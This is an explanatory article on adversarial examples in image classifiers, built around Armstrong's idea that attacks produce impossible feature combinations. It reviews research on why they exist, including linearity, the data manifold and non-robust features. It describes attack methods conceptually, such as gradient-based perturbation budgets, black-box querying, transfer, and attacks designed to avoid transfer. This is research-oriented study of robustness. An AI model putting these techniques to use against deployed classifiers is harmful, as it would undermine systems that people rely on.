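# Adversarial examples as inputs that combine features the world never pairs

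## The pig classified as an airliner, and the idea of incompatible features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or composed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, but researchers have found similar failures in speech recognition, question answering and spam filtering. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2004, and interest grew sharply after 2013, when they showed that neural networks were vulnerable too. There are several competing explanations. Stuart Armstrong's *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins* (2020), a short post on a forum for AI alignment research, proposes that an adversarial example leads a model to report features that never occur together in the world, such as an airliner with fur. Armstrong drew the hopeful conclusion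 that more capable systems should be harder to fool.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define an adversarial example as a sample of input data that someone has modified very slightly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines it more broadly, as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The broader definition has an advantage because some adversarial examples don't start from a natural image. Lecture notes from an MIT course, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), reproduce pictures of pure random noise that needed only one small calculated adjustment for a network to classify them as an airplane with at least 50% confidence.

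### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in a list of brightness values, one for each colour of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs another set of numbers. The list passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Early layers respond to edges and spots, later ones to larger patterns. A feature is any property of the input that the model computes and uses, whether or not a person can see it. A detector is the part of the model that indicates whether a particular feature is present.

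The last layer gives each class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function, which the lecture slides *Attacking Neural Networks* include in their outline of a network, then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Logits of 5 for "pig", 3 for "wild boar" and 1 for "airliner" become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

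*A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples*, a post on Gradient Science, the blog of Aleksander Mądry's research group at MIT, shows two versions of a photograph of a pig that look the same to a person. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, labels the original correctly but labels the altered version "airliner" with high confidence. No pixel value differs between the two by more than 0.005, which is about one and a quarter steps on the 256-step brightness scale of ordinary image files.

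In *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Mądry and Kolter reported probabilities of 91% for "pig" before the change and 99% for "airliner" after it. The image is still a standard teaching example, and Sharan (2025) used a version with 90% and 99.9% in the first lecture of a university course. The size of the change matters more than the exact percentages. In the 2018 version, the airliner had a probability of at most 9% before the change, so the odds favoured the pig by at least ten to one. Afterwards they favoured the airliner by at least 99 to one. The odds therefore moved by a factor of at least about a thousand, which is a shift of at least about 6.9 in the gap between the two logits. No pixel value changed by more than 1/200 of its range.

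The pattern that produces this swing looks like noise, but it is far from random. *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples* points out that Inception-v3 is much more robust to random changes of similar size. In tests that Mądry and colleagues describe, random noise turned inputs into adversarial examples only a small fraction of the time, whereas calculated steps produced them in abundance. The network is therefore reasonably robust to random changes, but it fails when the input changes in particular directions that someone has to search for.

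### Terms for attacks and defences

The attacker adds a perturbation, usually written δ, to a natural input x, producing x + δ. Without a limit on δ, the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could paste an airliner over the pig. The usual limit is a budget, written ε (epsilon), which sets the maximum size of the perturbation under a stated norm. A norm is a rule for turning a list of changes into one size. The L∞ norm takes the largest single change in the list. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

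The measured size of a perturbation depends heavily on the choice of norm. The standard Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. If every value changes by the full 0.005, the perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.005 and an L2 size of about 2.6. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L∞ size of 1, two hundred times the limit used for the pig, but an L2 size of only 1.7, smaller than the pig's. Norms also fail to capture some changes that people would regard as small. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture changes many pixel values by a lot, and Mądry and Kolter report that a rotation and a shift together are enough to fool leading vision models.

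Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong answer. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, training searches for weights θ that make the loss small, where the loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct label y. The attacker holds θ fixed and searches over the perturbation instead:

maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ whose norm is at most ε.

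In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and makes the loss for that class as small as possible. An untargeted attack on a pig could succeed by reaching "wild boar", but a wild boar has nearly all of a pig's visible features, so little would conflict. An airliner has almost none of them, which makes the picture a useful example of Armstrong's idea.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, as the course slides *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) use the term, the attacker has the model's parameters, architecture and gradients. A gradient gives the direction in input space that raises a score or the loss fastest, and how steep the rise is. With black-box access, the attacker has none of these and must work from the outputs, though they may know the general type of network. Limiting access protects a model less than it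 may seem to. Mądry and Kolter ask whether it gives security and answer "In short: No". Attackers can use repeated queries to build adversarial examples or to reconstruct the model.

Attackers can also rely on transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model or task it was not built for. According to *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples*, many perturbations transfer between networks with different random initializations and between networks with different architectures. This makes it hard to attribute the pig's misclassification to an accident in one network's weights. The same post reports that some perturbations still work after the image is printed on an office printer and photographed with a smartphone, so an attacker does not need direct control of the pixels.

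Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy can overestimate the model's true robustness within that budget but not underestimate it, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

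### A grin without a cat

Armstrong's model has three variables. C is true when a cat is around, N is the number of legs on the cat, and G is true when the cat is grinning. If C is false, then N must be 0 and G must be false. If N can be any whole number from 0 to 4, the three variables have 20 conceivable settings, and this constraint permits 11 of them, ten with a cat and one without.

A network trained to find C, N and G in pictures contains only detectors that respond to patterns in pixels. The rules hold for cats, but in Armstrong's example no part of the network enforces them. Some input may therefore activate the grin detector but not the cat detector, like the Cheshire cat in *Alice in Wonderland*, whose grin remains after the cat has gone. The network will then output one of the nine settings that the rules exclude. An unnatural combination is a set of features that never, or almost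 never, occurs together in natural inputs.

Such combinations are sometimes correct. Armstrong's other examples include the god Anubis, who has a jackal's head on a human body, and the dragon, a huge flying lizard with fiery breath and human intelligence. A network that reports a jackal's head and a human body in a drawing of Anubis is right. Photographs can also contain unusual combinations. *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples* mentions sheep in a tree as a scene that neural networks interpret differently from people. The pig is different because the picture contains no airliner, so at least one of the reported features must be false.

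Inception-v3 only scores classes against one another and does not output whether the object has wings or fur, so Armstrong asks readers to imagine a network that does. He supposes that this network would label the altered pig "airliner" and also output "has fur" but not "has wings". He bases three logically independent claims on this example.

According to the claim about the model's internal state, the false label conflicts with other features the model detects. This is an empirical question that the pig example alone cannot settle, because it shows only the label the model assigned.

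Armstrong notes that an attacker could also flip "has wings" and "has fur" so that all the features agree, but writes that "hopefully, the more features that need to be faked, the harder it would become". He is right to hedge, because an attacker *needs* to fake the wings only if some mechanism compares them with the label and acts on a mismatch. If the network computes both but outputs only the label, the attacker can ignore the wings. Even with such a mechanism, the added difficulty could be large or negligible, and Armstrong doesn't estimate it.

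He infers from the rising effort needed to make adversarial examples that algorithms will get better at avoiding them as they get smarter. This further assumes that smarter systems would compute more of the relevant features and use them to check one another, and that the added effort would exceed what attackers can manage. It seems natural to expect a more capable system to know more about pigs, but it is less obvious that it would apply that knowledge to a doctored photograph.

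Armstrong makes this last claim only for cases where the question put to the system is clear. Pigs and airliners are sharply distinct in the world as it is, so there is a fact about which of them a photograph shows, and further features can help to establish it. He doubts that the same holds for an underdefined concept such as "human happiness". If people cannot say whether a strange situation counts as happiness, there is no correct label for the extra features to support. Robust accuracy also loses its meaning there, because measuring it requires correct labels. He has a similar worry about pigs and airliners once an algorithm starts to optimise them, since the results might not clearly be either.

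A commenter on the post objected that the pig image is equally consistent with the opposite explanation. The attack may also have made the network detect wings and no fur, in which case the detected features would agree with the false label.

Armstrong replied that the network would in that case be wrong about wings and fur as well as about the pig, and that an adversarial input which must get more features right is harder to construct, because it no longer amounts to moving in a straight line. The commenter, who admitted to having no experience of how this works internally, answered with a toy model in which an attacker can shift the output of any neuron by an amount d with an effort of d². Shifting one neuron by 10 then takes an effort of 100. Shifting ten neurons by 1 each takes a total effort of 10, and if their effects on the label add up, the label moves just as far. Under these assumptions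 the easiest strategy is to fake many features slightly, which is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong hoped. The detectors for fur and wings, which sit close to the output, would be almost as badly fooled as the label itself, and the attacker would have more trouble with low-level features such as edges and dots.

The toy model proves little about real attacks because it lets the attacker adjust neurons one by one, which an attacker who can only alter pixels cannot do. Armstrong's argument is no stronger, and he described the post as a relatively fun introduction to thinking about features and consistency. The later sections test his three claims and the commenter's alternative against the mathematics and experiments, including some experiments that check whether related features change along with the label.

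## Why training does not teach a classifier to reject unnatural combinations

The training set of an image classifier contains pigs and airliners but no furry object with a fuselage. Engineers adjust the weights to make the average loss on that set small. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, write this average as

(1/n) × [loss(x₁, y₁) + … + loss(xₙ, yₙ)],

where the n labelled examples come from a single distribution, the kind of picture the application deals with. An input unlike any of the examples contributes nothing to the sum. Two networks that agree on every pig and every airliner have the same loss, even if one would label a furry airliner "pig" and the other "airliner", so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. What the finished network outputs for such an object depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and the way the training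 procedure extends a pattern beyond the data.

### The probability of a label and the probability of an input

More data of the same kind would not remove the problem, because a classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture, which is different from the probability of the picture itself. By Bayes' rule,

p(pig | x) / p(airliner | x) = [p(x | pig) × p(pig)] / [p(x | airliner) × p(airliner)].

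Suppose that one picture is a million times rarer than another among pictures of pigs, and also a million times rarer among pictures of airliners. The two factors cancel, so even a perfect classifier would give both pictures the same odds of pig versus airliner, and its output would not show that one is unusual. A model that estimates how probable an input is could detect the rare picture, and some defences rely on such models.

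The softmax function also divides a total probability of 1 among the classes the network was trained on, so a network with ten classes always gives at least one of them 10% or more. In practice the figure is much higher. Sehwag and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, on images that belonged to none of the ten. Their illustrative sample received labels such as "truck", "horse" and "frog" with a mean confidence of 0.53. After an attacker perturbed similar images, they were labelled "cat" with a confidence of 1.00.

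In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested networks trained on handwritten digits on 10,000 images of random noise. They counted an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 50%. One network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They then replaced the softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, which allowed the network to answer "none of these". The error rate fell only to 68%. Being forced to choose a digit therefore accounts for some of the errors, but most of them remain without it.

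A radial basis function network, whose output for a class is high only close to a stored centre, did much better. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it made no errors on the noise images. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%. So some classifiers do have low confidence away from their data. But such units generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues built deeper models with enough of this behaviour to resist attacks, the models had high error even on their training set.

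In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how much of the input space a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9, repeating this many times. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied substantially in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. Natural photographs of one class varied substantially in about 10, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly rise and fall together.

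The figure of 3,060 depends partly on the method, since random noise already varies in every direction. Adjusting the noise until the network labelled it "cat" left nearly all of that variation in place. The figure shows that images the network confidently labels "cat" lie close to noise images of every sort, not that the network labels almost everything "cat". The result also held for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Images that CLIP matched strongly to a string of random letters varied in as many directions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

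### Evidence that adds up

The output in these empty regions follows from how the network combines features. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it. Suppose, as an invented example, that this layer contains three detectors with values between 0 and 1, and that

airliner logit − pig logit = −4 × fur + 3 × wings + 3 × fuselage.

For a pig, the fur detector reads 1 and the others read 0, which gives a sum of −4 and, if these are the only two classes, a probability of 98.2% for "pig". An airliner gives +6 and a probability of 99.8% for "airliner". The rule classifies both correctly. If an attacker leaves the fur at 1 and raises the detectors for wings and fuselage to 0.7, the sum becomes −4 + 2.1 + 2.1 = +0.2. The two weaker signals together outweigh the full-strength fur, and the probability of "airliner" is 55%, although no object has all three features.

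A network could avoid this with an extra term, −k × fur × fuselage, that penalises the airliner when the two features occur together. With k = 5, the sum would drop from +0.2 to −3.3, and the label would return to "pig". But training would never bring k to this value. The gradient that adjusts k contains the product of fur and fuselage, which is 0 in every training picture because at least one of the two features is 0, so k stays at its starting value. Real detectors are rarely at exactly 0, so k would drift a little, but no training picture would push it firmly towards 5.

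Rejecting the picture as neither a pig nor an airliner is even harder. Subtracting the same penalty from both logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits.

Real networks have many layers, and the earlier ones can compute combinations of features when the training data reward it. But ordinary photographs put only modest pressure on a network to check whether the parts belong to one possible object, because local evidence is enough for most of the classification task. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports results for BagNets, networks restricted to small patches of the image so that they cannot use long-range spatial relationships. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class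 among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels the figure was 86.4%, against 92.9% for ResNet-50, a comparable network without the restriction.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues directly tested what happens when features conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to give the shape of one object the texture of a different one. Their best-known picture is a cat with an elephant's skin. Unlike with the altered pig, anyone can see that the combination is unnatural.

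The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, spread evenly over 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They kept only photographs that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so that later errors could not be due to an unrecognisable source photograph. From these they made 1,280 conflicting images. Ten people saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that limited further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told participants there was no right or wrong answer.

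Many of the images were hard for both people and networks, and Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Among those answers, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture. AlexNet chose the shape 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4% for a picture of elephant skin alone and 63.9% for the cat-shaped version. The next two classes for the cat-shaped version were "indri", a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. That left about 0.1% for the other 997 classes, including every breed of cat. The cat shape reduced the network's confidence in the elephant, but most of the lost probability went to the indri, which is unrelated to either source image.

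Whether a classifier relies more on shape or texture depends on its training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the network trained on the original images. This fits the additive picture, in which training weights each feature by how well it predicts the label. But the new network still had to assign a class to every image with conflicting cues, and it was not trained to be less confident when cues conflict.

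Later work has questioned what the percentages measure. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the texture images also carried colour and pieces of outline, that the texture took up more of each picture than the shape did, and that the icons may have nudged people towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that style transfer had not cleanly separated the two cues in some images. These are good reasons to distrust the size of the gap between people and networks, but they matter less for the narrower point that a network given an impossible object will usually name one of its parts.

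*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that a network may still encode an object's shape in its middle layers even when it labels the object by texture. This bears on Armstrong's claim about the model's internal state, because the losing feature can be present inside the network but have too little weight to change the label.

### Many small changes in one direction

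Style transfer changes a picture drastically, whereas the perturbation on the pig was invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such a small change can have a large effect. Take a linear score, w·x, in which each input value xᵢ has a weight wᵢ. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no input value may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by moving every value the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign. The shift is then

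ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The limit on each pixel stays the same as n grows, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With ε = 0.005 and weights of size 0.01, the shift is 0.005 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 7.5. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical total would then be only about 0.02, because it grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388. This is why a calculated perturbation changed the pig's label when random noise of the same size did not.

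Inception-v3 takes larger images, so if it were linear, an average weight of about 0.005 in the difference between the two logits would have been enough to change its classification from pig to airliner.

The argument also supports part of what the commenter on Armstrong's post suggested. An attacker can adjust individual pixels but not individual neurons, and the most efficient approach is to change a great many pixels slightly.

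Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after a perturbation with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. The pattern they added did not look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

Training leaves weights in place that an attacker can exploit, partly for the same reason as with the penalty k. If a pixel in the margin is 0 in every training image, its weight never moves from its random starting value, because each training step changes the weight in proportion to the pixel's value. The weight does no harm on natural images, where it always multiplies 0. But an attacker who brightens the pixel makes its weight affect the output, and can do the same with every other margin pixel, choosing whichever sign helps. More generally, these steps never change a linear model's weights in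 any direction in which no training image has a component. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all weights, would reduce the effect.

Deep networks are not linear, but many are built from units that output either 0 or a weighted sum, so they compute a linear function within each small region of input space and a different one in the next. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are linear enough for the same reasoning to apply, and they reliably fooled them with perturbations based on the sign of the gradient. Their explanation became one of the most widely accepted accounts of why adversarial examples exist.

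*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by calculating exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. This rules out the simplest version of the assumption, in which both images lie in the same linear piece. It is weaker evidence against the idea that many small effects add up, because the slope can change slightly at every border and still point the same way overall. But the formula ε × m × n is then only a rough guide for deep networks, and one has to measure how steeply the score keeps rising.

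### Errors on and off the manifold

If missing data were the main cause, adversarial examples should lie away from natural images, in directions that the data never take. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this directly in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They treat the images that the world produces as a manifold, a thin set within the space of all possible pixel values. Tilting or stretching a letter A moves the image along the manifold, while adding speckles to the background moves it off.

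Nobody knows exactly where the manifold lies for most kinds of image, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them by known amounts. After attacking a classifier in the usual way, they searched for the image on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had moved the image at almost a right angle to the manifold. They found the same pattern on real handwritten characters, using a cruder estimate of the manifold.

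*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares such errors to optical illusions, in which mechanisms that normally help people see give wrong results on unusual inputs.

Stutz and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. More images made the classifier better on ordinary test images but barely changed how often the usual attacks succeeded. Only adversarial training clearly changed the attacks' success rate. The argument from missing data predicts this, because extra natural images still provide no information about the space around them. The experiments used small networks and simple pictures, so the result may differ for large photographs.

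The finding supports Armstrong less strongly, because an off-manifold image is not necessarily an unnatural combination in his sense. A letter A with faint speckles does not occur naturally, but it need not contain features that exclude each other. Combining incompatible features, such as fur and a fuselage, takes an image off the manifold, but so do many other changes.

Some adversarial examples stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues searched for them by changing the tilt, size or position of a letter instead of its individual pixels, and accepted a result only if the letter's true label stayed the same. For handwritten characters, they first had to learn an approximate manifold, and one change along it removed the tail of an 8. These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than the usual ones, and they became rarer as the training set grew, in step with the ordinary error rate.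 Stutz and colleagues concluded that they are ordinary test errors found by deliberate search.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, shows how close such errors can be to randomly chosen points. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and found no errors on 20 million more points. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, where every position is equally probable and has a known correct label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

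The explanation is that most of the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Any one coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and all its errors sit in a single cap around one pole, which keeps them as far as possible from other points on average. To cover 1% of the area, the cap must extend to within about 0.10 of the equator, so most points are close to its edge. By the approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10 for any classifier with a 1% error rate, whatever its architecture.

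In a simpler network whose boundary can be written as a formula, training on a million points left most of the boundary's 500 axes with the wrong length. The network's estimated error rate was still far below one in a billion, because the errors in different axes cancelled in the sum at a typical point, but an attacker looks for the rare point where they do not cancel.

The coordinates of a point on a sphere do not exclude one another in the way that fur excludes a fuselage, so the experiment shows that a classifier can have nearby errors without incompatible features. A defender of Armstrong's account could reply that these errors are unnatural combinations too, since the coordinates that cause them almost never turn up in a random sample. But by that standard every mistake of a very accurate classifier would qualify, and the account would explain nothing.

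The sphere result is less informative about photographs. Gilmer and colleagues found that the bound did not hold even for handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them, whereas an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A digit classifier with about 1% error could therefore, in principle, keep its errors roughly five times further away, so the ordinary network's vulnerability must also depend on which features it learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also judges that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

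## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The explanations so far trace adversarial examples to gaps in what training teaches a network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead argue, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that photographs contain faint patterns that reliably go with particular classes, and that networks learn these patterns because they help with classification. On this account, an attacker replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another, so the altered photograph of the pig contains real evidence for "airliner" that people cannot see.

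Ilyas gave Communications of the ACM the example of a dog's floppy ear, which stays recognisable after small changes to its pixels. A very faint pattern may identify a dog just as well, but changes that small can hide it or turn it into the pattern of another class.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over natural images. Writing E for the average over natural images and their labels, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

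E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still points to the right class on average after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

E[minimum over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature has an average usefulness clearly above 0 on natural images, but an attacker can push that average below 0, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

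A faint feature can be both more useful and more fragile than a visible one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each picture. The visible one averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the faint one averages +0.1 and −0.1. Within each class, their standard deviations are 1 and 0.05. If both follow bell curves, the visible measurement alone classifies 84% of pictures correctly and the faint one 98%. After scaling, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89. An attacker who can shift either measurement by 0.2 can reduce the visible one's usefulness to 0.57 and the faint one's to −0.89, so the faint measurement now points to the wrong class.

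Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model of this kind, in which the best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance. In this example the weights are 1 and 40. A typical dog scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and a shift of −0.2 in the faint measurement lowers the score to −3, which means "cat". Under the attacker's norm, a shift of 0.2 is equally small in either measurement, but for the faint one it amounts to four standard deviations. In their model, the vulnerability comes from this mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the natural spread of the data.

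Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that lowers the loss, whether it is robust or not. Adversarial training, in a close approximation that Ilyas and colleagues solve, acts as if each variance σ² had grown to

σ²/2 + a + √(aσ² + σ⁴/4),

where a increases with the attacker's budget. With a = 0.1, the weight of the visible measurement falls from 1 to 0.84 and that of the faint one from 40 to 0.85. Clean accuracy drops from 98.7% to 86%, while robust accuracy against an L2 budget of 0.2 rises from 9% to 79%. The classifier becomes harder to fool because it gives up most of the information in the faint measurement.

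### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real perturbations contain such information. They first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For every training image, they chose a target class and took 100 small gradient steps towards it, limiting the perturbation's L2 size to 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 0.009, a little over two steps on the 256-step brightness scale. They then replaced the correct label with the target class, so a picture of a bird might be labelled "cat".

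To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on it from scratch, then tested the network on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing about real cats, and its accuracy would have been around 10% or lower.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network's accuracy was 63.3%. When the researchers instead used the next class in the list as the target, so that all birds became "cat" and all deer became "dog", accuracy was 43.7%. The same architecture reached 95.3% after training on the original images. The experiment also worked on larger photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine groups of animals, where accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with shifted ones.

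The lower figures are the stronger evidence, because random targets could let a network learn from visible features, as Gabriel Goh had demonstrated. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain this with a visible feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling, the feature averages 0 under both labels. If the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards the target, its average becomes +0.1 among pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". A network could learn to recognise real cats from this small difference.

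Shifted labels close the loophole. With only these two classes, every picture labelled "cat" would show a dog, and the nudge would move its visible feature only from −1 to −0.9. A network that learned from this feature would call real dogs "cat". Ilyas and colleagues tested for this kind of error by also scoring the new CIFAR-10 network's answers against the shifted labels, and only 16.2% matched. They then repeated the procedure with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network, which relies less on faint patterns. The network trained on these images gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

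The result makes Armstrong's idea more precise. The altered pig combines the visible features of a pig with faint patterns typical of airliners, and natural photographs almost never contain both. But the result doesn't support his guess that a "has wings" detector would stay off. A network that learned to detect wings from photographs would probably also use faint patterns that accompany wings, so a perturbation that imitates an airliner could activate the detector. The experiment recorded only class labels, so it doesn't show whether this would happen.

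People may be able to see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them. Guessing a machine's answer from a list is much easier than noticing the pattern unprompted, so the finding only slightly weakens the claim that the features are invisible.

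### A dataset of robust features

If faint patterns cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should produce a more robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image, they picked a second image at random and altered it over 1,000 steps until the network's last layer before the logits had nearly the same values for both. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. Any feature that the network ignored came from the random image, so it had no consistent relation to the label.

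Ilyas and colleagues also built a comparison dataset in the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks they trained, with attack budgets measured in the L2 norm.

| Training method and dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
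| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, filtered by the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, filtered by the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the data affect the vulnerability. But robust accuracy was still far below what adversarial training achieved.

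Later tests found a larger gap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and found only limited robustness against L∞ perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the dataset and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to build it.

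Crawford and colleagues examined the successful attacks and concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. They argue that a dataset does not fully determine which features a network learns. A picture may show a clear ear, but an ordinary network can detect it through fine details that are easy to change. If they are right, filtering the images cannot replace adversarial training, because ordinary training can build a fragile detector for a robust feature.

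### Why attacks transfer between networks

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a faint pattern helps to identify airliners in photographs, two networks trained separately are both likely to learn it. A perturbation that adds the pattern to fool one network will then also affect the other.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that different networks often misclassify the same image and assign it the same wrong class. They suggested that the networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and that this classifier's weights stay similar when it is trained on different samples of that data. Ilyas and colleagues' account is compatible with this, but adds that the weights are similar because they reflect patterns that really predict the class.

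To test the explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the CIFAR-10 images with shifted labels, which had been perturbed against a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images also tended to be more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the ResNet-50, as expected if both results depend on shared features. With only five architectures, though, the pattern could also reflect some other similarity to ResNet-50. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose instead that interference between features that share directions inside a network explains both the relabelling result and transfer.

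### Adversarial examples that carry no such evidence

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper, including Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran showed how to build adversarial examples that fool one network but contain almost nothing another can learn from. He trained a target network f and ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ that differed from it only in their random starting weights. His attack added a second term to the usual targeted loss, so that it minimised

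loss(f, x + δ, wrong class) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, true class).

The second term penalises any change that would also mislead the other ten networks. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack still fooled f on 98.6% of attempts, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary attack. But on a newly trained network not used in the search, it produced the intended wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

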